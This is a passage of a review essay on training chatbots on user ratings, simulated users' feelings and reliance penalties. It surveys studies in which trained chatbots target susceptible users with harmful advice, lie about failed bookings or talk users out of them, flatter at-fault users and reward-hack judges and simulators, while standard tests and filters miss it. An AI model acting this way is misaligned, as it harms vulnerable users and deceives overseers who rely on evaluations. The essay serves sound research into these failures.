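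The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. When a man three days off methamphetamine was worried about staying awake at work, the model wrote in its reasoning that a small dose would help him keep his job and feel worthy. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, and the researchers needed an unusually insistent prompt to get it. Still, an auditor who checked only whether the model expressed concern for users would find that it often did.

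### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two repairs, one of which was to mix examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. This barely reduced the harm in therapy-talk, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

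The other fix used a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried giving the judge a general question about harm, a written list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

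The filters failed in two ways. In booking-assistance, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often missed this, even though it had been told that the user couldn't see the failed booking. In therapy-talk, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful.

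*On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs* offers a possible explanation for the therapy-talk result. Among the conversations that pass the filter, slightly more indulgent replies may still get better ratings, and the model may extrapolate from that trend. If so, a developer would have to remove the trend from the data as well as the bad examples, which is much harder.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, give some reason to think the outcome is less inevitable. They adapted three of the environments and trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of susceptible and other users. In therapy-talk, larger models exploited susceptible users much less than smaller ones did, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the advice and politics environments, larger models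 exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

The chatbot's role explained part of this reversal. When the researchers told the models in the advice environment that they were therapists, the larger ones no longer exploited users more than the smaller ones did. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but also seem better at noticing that a user wants validation. Size alone did not prevent exploitation in therapy-talk, where two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

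Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to emerge under any training method because the feedback causes it. Their procedure selects the highest- and lowest-rated of 160 different conversations, so a rare harmful reply can enter training if its rating is high enough. Eshuijs and colleagues used a method that compares five replies to the same prompt, so training mostly reinforces what the model already tends to do. Prior safety training can then limit harmful behavior. The choice of method therefore probably matters, though safety training plainly failed to limit such behavior in some environments.

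Models could also earn approval harmlessly. Replies in the therapy and advice environments scored higher if they asked the user a question, and lower if they refused or recommended a professional. In therapy-talk, many of the larger models pleased susceptible users without encouraging them to do damage.

### How much the simulation proves

Both experiments are open to the obvious objection that their users were language models. The researchers instructed some of them to play people who wanted permission for bad behaviour, and training produced a chatbot that gave it. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their design are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always breaks and harmful choices that always turn out pleasantly at first.

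Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. The simulated users therefore don't have to resemble most people. If a small minority of real users reward manipulation, the 2% result suggests that a chatbot would learn to target them. It is reasonable to expect such a minority, because people like validation, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and can't always see what the chatbot did. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. An experiment on real people in distress would have been expensive and hard to defend ethically.

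This is a good reply to the charge that the whole result is an artefact, but it leaves a good deal open. The simulated minority reliably rewarded permission, and in the colour experiment the cue identified them every time. Real people are less consistent, and someone who is grateful for an excuse one day may resent it the next. That inconsistency would slow the targeting down, though nobody knows by how much. A thumbs-up also differs from a wellbeing answer. A smoker might like a reply that tells him to carry on smoking, but still admit on a questionnaire that he is unhappy about his health.

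Evidence from products is only suggestive. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people toward dangerous acts happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. They think the training could have contributed, but public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

### Real people and flattering advice

Experiments with human participants fill part of this gap. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models did so 49% more often than people, on average. When a Reddit forum's community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

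The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those who got the affirming version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, a reduction of roughly 10%. Both effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply.

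Participants preferred the chatbot that had this effect on them. Across the experiments, they rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher. In the live chats, they also trusted the affirming chatbot's competence and integrity more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

Participants who were told that the advice came from a person trusted the source more than those who were told it came from an AI, but flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally. A cold, machine-like style didn't weaken the effect either. So a developer who makes a chatbot sound less friendly, or reminds users that it is a machine, could see its ratings fall while it misleads users just as much.

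The most useful result for a wellbeing score is that ratings and conduct moved in opposite directions. A developer who asked "Did this conversation help you?" would very likely have picked the sycophantic version. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, and some of their findings are weaker than they sound. "Dependence" here means trust and a stated intention to return, observed after one session. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Less willingness to apologise is a harm only if an apology was due. A crowd had judged the participant's side to be wrong in the imagined disputes, but the live chats concerned private conflicts in which the other person may have been at fault.

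Flattery may also make users feel better by convincing them they were right, so training a chatbot on even a sincere, well-designed question about life satisfaction could reward it. The harm would fall first on people outside the survey, such as a sister who never gets her apology.

### Asking weeks later, through somebody else

Instead of surveying users at the end of a chat, developers could have an independent research firm contact them three weeks later and ask about their lives, without mentioning the chatbot. This would be a considerable improvement, though it would help much more against some ways of inflating the answers than others.

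Delaying the survey works best against temporary changes in mood. In the four-week trial, the warm versions of the chatbot no longer had an advantage on the questionnaires by the end of the month. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Daily users are never more than a few hours from their last conversation, so a chatbot that knew the survey date could cheer them up that morning. The firm would therefore have to vary the dates and keep them secret.

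Waiting also exposes some deceptions, since a customer whose booking doesn't exist will find out at the airport. But the delay has to be long enough for the pleasure to fade and the harm to appear. In action-advice, the simulated user enjoyed the harmful choice at first and rated the chatbot highly. A three-week delay is long enough for someone to regret a gambling spree, but much too short for most of the harm from smoking to appear.

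Having an outside firm question users does more to counter their wish to please than the delay does. In the four-week trial, participants' sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Attached users may therefore become more loyal over time, particularly if they think their answers will decide whether the chatbot changes or disappears. They have less reason to protect it when a stranger asks only about sleep, work and friends.

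Having an outsider run the survey helps only up to a point, however. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to manipulate than users because the model has no information about the individual who will rate it. An independent survey doesn't provide that protection if the user is still the one answering, because the chatbot has had weeks to learn what that user is like and the surveyor only records the answers.

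Flattery is a harder case. Cheng and colleagues took their measurements straight after the conversation, so their experiments can't show whether the inflated sense of being right lasts three weeks. The delay removes it from the score if it fades, but not if it lasts or the chatbot renews it every evening.

Response shift may get worse, since a longer delay gives the user's standards more time to change. Quality-of-life researchers partly correct for this by asking people to rate their earlier life again by their present standard. Suppose a user rated her life 4 in January and 7 in June, but in June she rates January again as a 6. By her present standard, she has gained one point instead of three. This method depends on her memory of January, which the chatbot may also have influenced if she has been talking to it about her life all spring.

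Drop-out gets worse as well, unless the firm works hard to prevent it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of the companion service Character.AI, surveyed 1,182 users at the start and 439 of them (37%) about a year later. Suppose 37 of every 100 users answer a follow-up and rate their lives 7 on average, on a scale of 0 to 10. The average for all 100 could be anywhere from 2.6 to 8.9, depending on how the other 63 would have answered. With the 95% response that Luettgau and colleagues achieved in their advice trial, the range would be 6.65 to 7.15. These are extreme cases, and people skip surveys for many reasons unrelated to unhappiness. But unlike a pop-up in the app, an outside firm can register users at the start, pursue those who quit, and count each of them under the version of the chatbot they first received.

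Even a trustworthy delayed answer is hard to train on. A user who has 20 conversations in a month, with 15 replies in each, gives a single score for 300 replies, and the score doesn't show which of them helped. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. Williams and colleagues ran into a small version of it when optimizing conversations of up to ten turns. Training became unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than optimizing one or two turns had. They expect better methods to remove that obstacle, so the difficulty is a poor safeguard against harmful behaviour.

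A developer would be tempted to reward a prediction of the user's three-week answer instead of waiting for the real one, using an outcome-predicting reward model like the kind Anderson and colleagues propose. The prediction is available immediately, which brings back the problem that the delay was supposed to solve. If users who sign off cheerfully tend to give good answers three weeks later, the reward model will learn to score cheerful goodbyes highly, and the chatbot will learn to elicit them.

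## Training on simulated users' feelings

A language model can play the user and report a feeling after every reply, so developers don't have to wait three weeks for an answer. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot this way at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Theirs is the closest published work to training directly on a wellbeing measure, although it measures only a simulated user's momentary mood.

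### From a feeling to a reward

The simulated user comes from SAGE, a test of emotional skill that many of the same researchers had published two months earlier. A language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, receives a persona, a backstory and an intention that it must not state. For example, it might play an impatient 28-year-old singing teacher who wants praise for how he handled a dispute.

After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator works through a fixed set of questions. It considers what the reply was trying to convey, whether that fits the hidden intention, what is going through the character's mind, and how the character feels about the reply. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by as much as 10 points, and writes the character's next message to match. The conversation ends when the score reaches the top or bottom of the scale, or after at most 10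 turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

A conversation that ends at 68 earns 0.68, whatever the chatbot said along the way.

Wang and colleagues wrote 500 training scenarios around eight user intentions, which were hidden from the chatbot, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some users wanted help reflecting on their own part in a conflict, and others wanted practical advice. The chatbot was instructed to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

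The researchers compared two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with and without a reasoning step in which the model planned each reply before writing it. PPO with reasoning worked best, raising the average final score on 100 new scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model. The share of conversations that ended with a top score rose from 2% to 42%, and the share ending below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's ability in mathematics and coding barely changed.

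### What the model learned to say

Training moved the models from solving problems to offering sympathy. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common strategies in their replies, as labelled by DeepSeek-V3, while advice stayed rare. In the best model, deep empathy was about eight times as frequent as at the start of training. Its occasional advice began to raise the emotion score instead of lowering it, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned when to offer advice.

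That may be right, but the "deep empathy" category also includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to invent. The reported frequencies cover the whole category, so they don't show how much of the rise came from understanding the user better.

Models without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe stock lines such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". The PPO version still averaged 61.7, more than four times the untrained model's score, so the stock lines evidently didn't prevent the gain. They can't explain all of it, because the model also made better practical suggestions than before training.

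Wang and colleagues then tried a simulated user who was harder to please. The ordinary simulator could respond well to general encouragement that missed the user's hidden intention. The strict one revealed less about that intention and required replies to address it. It reacted positively to 33.1% of a set of sample replies, and the ordinary one to 52.4%.

Training with the strict simulator produced worse models. On the ordinary test, the score fell from 79.2 to 66.4 with reasoning and from 61.7 to 19.8 without it. These models also did worse on a strict version of the test. The researchers suggest that a weak model rarely produces a reply that a strict user likes, so it gets little feedback to learn from. A simulated user who accepts generic encouragement is easier to learn from, but also easier to exploit.

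### The case against reward hacking

Wang and colleagues argue that the model learned real empathy. They call the emotion score "verifiable" because the simulator follows set steps to work out each change and explains it in writing, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only a number. They also varied the simulated users so that no single preference would dominate.

Their main evidence is the length of the replies. Reward training often teaches models to pad their answers, but the best model was at first more concise than its counterpart without reasoning, and its replies grew longer only after its scores had risen. Padding is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain. Praise and agreement take so few words that length is a poor measure of them.

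The written explanations don't show whether a person would have felt better either, only why a language model raised the score. The evidence on that point comes from the original SAGE study, *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It reports a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of relationships, particularly in counselling. But no person filled in the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 produced both the emotion scores and the simulated users' private thoughts, then rated those thoughts against the questionnaire's statements, so the correlation mostly measures how consistent DeepSeek-V3 is with itself.

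The study also included a small human check, in which four annotators read 100 excerpts and judged whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. Their judgments matched the simulator's 85.3% of the time. That is good agreement, but the annotators were judging how a fictional person would feel, and nobody had yet trained a chatbot to improve the simulated user's emotion.

### Taking the user's side

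The obvious shortcut for a model trained this way is to agree with the user. Of RLVER's 500 simulated users, 66 wanted to hear that they were not at fault and 57 wanted praise for what they had done, together 24.6%. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained the same small model in RLVER's environment and varied only the share of users seeking such validation, from none to half.

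They then gave the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. Forum members had judged half the writers to be at fault. Two judge models counted how often a reply told the writer they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs.

The untrained model endorsed 34% of the at-fault writers. Training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged, but it rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of users who were validation-seekers. At the lower rate, a model trained with half its users seeking validation would endorse about half of the at-fault writers. Endorsement rose almost as much among at-fault writers who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as among those who didn't ask (13 points).

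The model might have become worse at recognising fault, or it might have become readier to endorse everybody. Signal-detection theory separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault writers whom the model endorses, $F$ the share of at-fault writers, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

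Here $d'$ measures how well the model distinguishes the two groups, and a lower $c$ means it endorses more readily. The untrained model had $H = 0.61$ and $F = 0.34$, so $d'$ was about 0.69. If $d'$ stays the same while $H$ rises to 0.75, $F$ must rise to about 0.49. The trained models roughly followed this pattern. They distinguished the groups at least as well as before, but endorsed both more often.

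Williams and colleagues' chatbots could pick up clues about which users were susceptible, and they targeted those users. RLVER's chatbot has few such clues. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's intention during training, their model also targeted particular users. It endorsed users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else.

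Training on a general rating of the whole conversation instead of the emotion score still produced most of the effect, even though the judge saw neither the user's intention nor the score. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy largely missed the effect. RLVER's released models also show it, though in the GRPO version it was only 3 to 6 points among at-fault writers who asked for honesty.

A forum's verdict is a crude measure of fault, and nobody followed up with any users. But the experiment shows that a developer can raise simulated users' mood partly by making a chatbot less candid, even when its replies aren't padded. The size of this effect depends largely on the mix of simulated users.

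### One model as trainer and examiner

DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both RLVER's training and its final test. The score of 79.2 therefore shows that the chatbot learned to satisfy DeepSeek-V3 in new scenarios, but not whether it also learned to support people.

*LOGIGEN* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for a user, gives an example of the second outcome. An agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards, and sooner, than one whose simulated user varied more. But it became worse at the tasks because it had learned to exploit patterns in the simulator's behaviour. A judge can also overrate a model that was trained on its scores. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trained a medical chatbot on simulated consultations, the automatic rater's scores correlated with clinicians' judgements but were systematically too high for the trained model.

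*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER with three newer judge models, on both the SAGE scenarios and EQ-Bench 3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and transcript analysis.

| Judge model | SAGE, untrained | SAGE, RLVER | EQ-Bench 3, untrained | EQ-Bench 3, RLVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 44.2 |
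| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 |

RLVER improved greatly on the SAGE scenarios according to all three judges, so it had not merely learned the quirks of DeepSeek-V3. But it barely improved on EQ-Bench 3. The model seems to have become better at satisfying SAGE-style simulated users without gaining much emotional intelligence more broadly. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so the size of the gap warrants some caution.

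A developer can at least test a chatbot with simulated users that were not used to train it. *MIMESIS* (2026) does this with nine user models. These nine language models may still share blind spots. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, cites evidence that simulated users can misjudge an agent's performance and expose different failures from those that real people encounter.

### Echo-N1: a judge that is harder to exploit

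Changing the reward model can also help. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot at the start-up NatureSelect and tried two kinds of reward model built from the same preference data. The scalar reward model gives each reply a number. The generative reward model writes out reasoning about what the particular user needs, then compares the reply with a reference answer. The reward is 1 if the reply is better and 0 otherwise.

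The scalar model picked the preferred reply in 98% of held-out pairs, against 93.3% for the generative model. But when the researchers used it as the reward, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length within a few training steps. The preferred replies in the data were usually longer, and the scalar model had learned to favour length itself. With the generative model, the reward rose steadily and the replies didn't grow out of control.

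Part of the generative model's advantage over the scalar model comes from how its reward is calculated. Once a reply beats the reference answer, exaggerating it earns no extra reward. Giving the scalar model a reference answer delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and binary rewards also delayed it. Neither change prevented the hacking, so the generative model's reasoning probably accounts for some of its advantage.

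Accuracy was just as misleading for a second reward, which encouraged the chatbot to sound human. One judge received only the reply, while another also received the conversation. The reply-only judge recognised 90.6% of a set of deliberately difficult examples, and the judge with context recognised 31.3%. Yet the reply-only judge led to severe reward hacking, in which the chatbot learned to sound natural while making little sense, so only the judge with context was usable.

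Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated support conversations, while its base model succeeded in none. Zhang and colleagues criticise SAGE for having one model both play the user and score the chatbot, and they gave those jobs to separate agents. But the separation was incomplete, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the reference answers for the empathy training and judged the final conversations. It also came first in the resulting ranking. Echo-N1 learned from single replies to fixed conversations, so its training never optimized how a user felt at the end of a conversation.

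### CARE: criteria that change with the conversation

Huang and colleagues start from the observation that a distressed person may need comfort first and practical help later. Their method, CARE, writes a new rubric before every reply. The rubric has criteria for understanding the situation, validating the emotion and helping the user to act, and the weights of these three dimensions add up to one. A judge model scores the reply on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average

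$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar{s}_d$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$ and $\bar{s}_d$ is the reply's average score on it. In one example, a user is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond. CARE gives a weight of 0.45 to action, 0.30 to understanding and 0.25 to emotion. The reply averages 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 on these, for a total of 3.25 out of 5. Warmer wording would help this reply less than a better plan for the pipe.

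When Huang and colleagues replaced RLVER's emotion score with CARE, results rose from 46.5 to 91.4 on SAGE under DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 44.2 to 55.9 on EQ-Bench 3. Holding the weights fixed reduced the SAGE result to 64.2, and holding the criteria fixed reduced it to 41.6. CARE's warmth scores on EQ-Bench 3 were slightly to clearly lower than RLVER's under all three judges, so extra warmth doesn't explain the improvement.

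Human annotators also preferred CARE's replies. Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology compared replies without knowing which model had written them. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6%, and those of a third model, MICA, 23.9%. This is better evidence than another language model's score, but it measures only the annotators' approval of single replies to someone else's problem.

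The rubrics predict such choices only moderately well. On 166 held-out pairs, they favoured the reply people had chosen in 59.4% of cases and the rejected one in 29.1%. The rubric writer and the judge model stay fixed while the chatbot trains, so the chatbot can still learn to exploit their errors. The tests in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* did not include CARE, which could plausibly do better or worse than RLVER on them. CARE's rubrics tend to prioritise validation early in a conversation, when a user who is in the wrong has often told only one side of the story.

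## Coldness when less use or less reliance is rewarded

Usage logs don't require a questionnaire or a simulated user, and a chatbot can't improve them by praising the user. A developer worried about emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to a chatbot, might therefore reward a fall in minutes of use. But use can fall either because the user's life has improved or because the chatbot has become less pleasant to talk to, and training can make the chatbot less pleasant much faster than it can improve the user's life.

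### Two ways to cut weekly use

Suppose a recently divorced man sleeps badly and talks to a chatbot ten times a week, for ten minutes each time. One version of the chatbot helps him keep regular hours and go back to his running club. He sleeps better and needs the chatbot only six times a week, so his use falls from 100 minutes to 60. Another version gives curt, unhelpful replies. He still lies awake and opens the app ten times a week, but he gives up after two minutes, so his use falls to 20. Let the reward be the share of his original use that has disappeared:

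$$r = \frac{100 - u}{100}$$

Here $u$ is his weekly use in minutes. The helpful version scores 0.4 and the curt one scores 0.8, so training would favour the curt version even though he is worse off with it.

Timing makes this worse. A curt reply is rewarded at once because it shortens tonight's conversation. Working on his sleep might take 130 minutes in the first week, for a reward of −0.3. A developer who waits several months before measuring avoids that early loss, but the curt version still scores higher. Stronger optimization doesn't help either, because he will always have new problems worth discussing with a helpful chatbot, but a sufficiently useless one can bring his use down to zero.

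The log doesn't show where the other 80 minutes went. He may spend them staring at the ceiling, or talking to another company's chatbot.

No public evidence shows that any company has rewarded a deployed model for lower usage. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) comes closest, describing less time in the product as often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also says in the post that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it hopes they will subscribe long term. The post doesn't mention rewarding lower use in training, and a company that depends on subscriptions has little commercial reason to do so. Penalties on reliance are closer to what developers work on.

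### Penalties on warmth and attachment

Developers have a reasonable case for discouraging attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots, set each participant's chatbot to one of five levels of warmth between −1 (coldest) and +1 (warmest). The warm versions left people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale than the cold ones did when each week's conversations ended. Overall, 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The warm versions brought no lasting gain in wellbeing, so a developer might think that training the attachment away would do little harm.

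But a measure of attachment has the same flaw as a measure of minutes. Suppose the divorced man sends the chatbot ten affectionate messages a week. He might send six once he has company at the running club, or two after the chatbot has rebuffed him a few times. A reward for fewer affectionate messages would again favour the version of the chatbot that rebuffs him.

Affection is also a poor sign of unhealthy reliance. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, points out that a threshold based on intensity would require someone to decide how much emotional support is too much. It looks instead for patterns in conversations, such as use that becomes compulsive or exclusive. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, defines dependence by what became secondary to the chatbot. Two people may both write that they love their evening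 chats, even though one chats after choir practice and the other has given up choir to chat. A penalty on affectionate language would treat them alike.

Questionnaires may not reliably measure dependence on AI. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that current scales of AI dependence didn't closely match young adults' own reports of being dependent.

In the four-week trial, attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting of about +0.5. It was lower at the warmest setting, where the chatbot's displays of emotion seem to have put people off, so a chatbot could in principle reduce attachment by becoming much warmer. But the researchers place the median model released in 2025 at +0.28, on the colder side of the peak. Training that starts there and moves in small steps would probably lower attachment by making the chatbot colder.

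A penalty doesn't have to make a chatbot colder if it is narrow and another part of the reward still favours good replies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Every five training steps, they used another language model to identify habits that the reward model seemed to encourage too much, such as stacking several questions in one reply, and it could add a penalty for one of them. On a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, the resulting model finally scored 3.79 for its therapeutic relationship with the patient, against 3.51 for a model trained without penalties. The unpenalised model had peaked at 3.76, so the penalties mainly preserved the relationship rather than improving it. But they targeted particular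 verbal habits, and a penalty on attachment would discourage much of what makes a counsellor easy to talk to.

### What OpenAI's emotional-reliance test measures

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance. A judge model grades replies, and the score is the share that contain nothing disallowed by OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI chose the test conversations because its existing models handled them badly, so the failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary conversations.

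OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published the same day, describes the behaviour that worries the company. Its main example is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition is much better than a count of minutes or affectionate words because it includes what the attachment has displaced.

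A pass still shows only that a reply did nothing forbidden. OpenAI describes a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. In its example of a good reply, the chatbot says it is glad the user enjoys their talks, explains that it wants to add to what people offer and not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A reply such as "I'm a program. You should talk to people you know" doesn't encourage dependence either, so it might well pass. The addendum reports no measure of warmth or of whether users felt rebuffed, saw more of their friends or moved to a companion app.

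OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare replies in difficult conversations about reliance, and they found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Clinicians can notice coldness that a list of forbidden content does not cover. But clinicians rating sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and they too judged replies without seeing what happened to the user.

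None of this shows that the test made ChatGPT colder. OpenAI doesn't say it used the score as a reward, and its example is friendly. OpenAI does use the same detailed guides to teach the model and track its performance, so the nearly doubled pass rate between August and October 2025 isn't fully independent evidence. A developer who trained directly on such a score would need another measure to keep the chatbot kind.

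### The "stoic" reward

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, want to make emotional distance part of the reward. Like Anderson and colleagues, they argue that rating single replies favours comfort over challenge. Too much comfort is a greater concern for teenagers than for adults, they say, because teenagers are still learning to manage their feelings, and they learn by getting through manageable stress. If a teenager decides that everyone at school hates her, a chatbot may help her more by asking for the evidence than by sharing her despair.

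Their proposed reward is

$$R_{\text{stoic}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) - \lambda_S \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(E(x),E(y)) - \tau\right)$$

where $x$ is the user's message and $y$ the reply. $E$ is a model trained on tweets that turns the sentiment of a text into a list of numbers, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jiao and colleagues suggest $\lambda_S = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$. A reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.05. A reply at 0.3 or below would lose nothing.

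The "max" makes the penalty a hinge, so it applies only when the similarity is above 0.3. Without the hinge, the reward would keep rising as the reply's sentiment moved away from the user's, and a reply with a similarity of −1 would earn a bonus of 0.13. The chatbot could then learn to respond to a miserable user with hostility or relentless cheer. Jiao and colleagues are right that the hinge removes the penalty's incentive for outright opposition, since the chatbot gains nothing by going below 0.3.

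The hinge penalty does not prevent indifference. A reply of "Noted" probably avoids it, as does a calm, thoughtful question. If a user's father has died, "Chin up!" may also avoid the penalty because its sentiment differs from the user's, while "I'm so sorry, that's terrible" may incur it. The penalty would also discourage a chatbot from sharing a user's delight at passing an exam.

A cold chatbot can also be sycophantic. It can tell the teenager in a flat tone that staying home from school is a sensible decision. Cheng and colleagues found that a machine-like style did not weaken the influence of flattering advice, so removing the emotion from an endorsement may not remove the harm.

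The penalty's effect depends largely on how helpfulness is scored. The penalty is at most 0.07, so if helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and a sympathetic reply scores 0.1 higher than a flat one, the sympathetic reply still earns more reward overall. Jiao and colleagues don't specify the scale. They also propose replacing human ratings with a language model's judgements based on two principles: separating feelings from facts and encouraging users to solve their own problems. In one of their examples, asking what the user has already tried is preferable to reassuring them directly. A helpfulness score based on these principles may do little to offset the penalty on sympathetic replies.

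Jiao and colleagues also propose a component that would estimate how upset the user is and, above some threshold, switch the chatbot into a "stoic mode" that suppresses emotional adjectives and unconditional validation. The chatbot would then be most reserved with the most upset users. They would set the threshold low and accept some false alarms. They acknowledge that people might find the chatbot unfeeling and leave for a more flattering competitor, and that it could respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm. They call for strict overrides in a crisis.

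Jiao and colleagues report no experiments on their proposal, but they suggest sensible ones, including tests of young people's ability to regulate their emotions before and after using such a chatbot. However, one of their proposed metrics is 1 minus the similarity in the penalty, computed with the same sentiment model. A chatbot trained on the penalty would do well on that metric almost automatically, whether or not it helped anybody.

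### Starting cold and turning cold

The best experimental evidence suggests that coldness does less harm than the example of the curt chatbot implies. In the four-week trial, the cold versions left participants no measurably worse off than the warm ones did, and participants found them about as helpful. The colder settings also reduced sycophancy in the researchers' tests. However, among participants who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those with the other versions.

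The trial separated a cold manner from poor help, but training on usage would not separate them. The researchers changed the chatbot's style and checked that its knowledge and reasoning stayed largely intact. They also paid participants to keep to a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't measure whether people would have used the cold versions less. Each participant's chatbot kept the same manner all month, so nobody got used to a warm companion and then lost it.

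To study how users react when a chatbot becomes colder, researchers have to rely on product updates. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Many users described the chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

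Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, catalogued 30 changes that interrupted people's relationships with chatbots. Companies had made half of these changes at least partly for safety or to comply with rules. The researchers analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of the changes. When a typical change took effect, the odds that a post or comment contained anxious language rose by 10.1%, and the odds for stressed language rose by 5.8%. Suicidal language rose by an estimated 11.5%, but the interval around that estimate includes no change.

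Stressed language then declined by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend. At that rate, the initial jump would disappear in roughly 15 days, just beyond the two weeks studied. The decline is somewhat reassuring, but people may have found another chatbot or stopped posting rather than recovered.

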